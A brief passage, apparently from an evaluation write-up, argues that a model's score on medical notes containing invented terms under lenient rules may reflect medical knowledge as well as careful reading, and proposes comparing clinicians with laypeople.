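The last row matters because the score with invented terms and lenient rules can reflect medical knowledge as well as input handling. A model may still use medical knowledge to decode the invented terms and to interpret the rest of the note. If clinicians also did much better than laypeople on the invented terms, that would be another reason not to attribute the whole score to careful reading.
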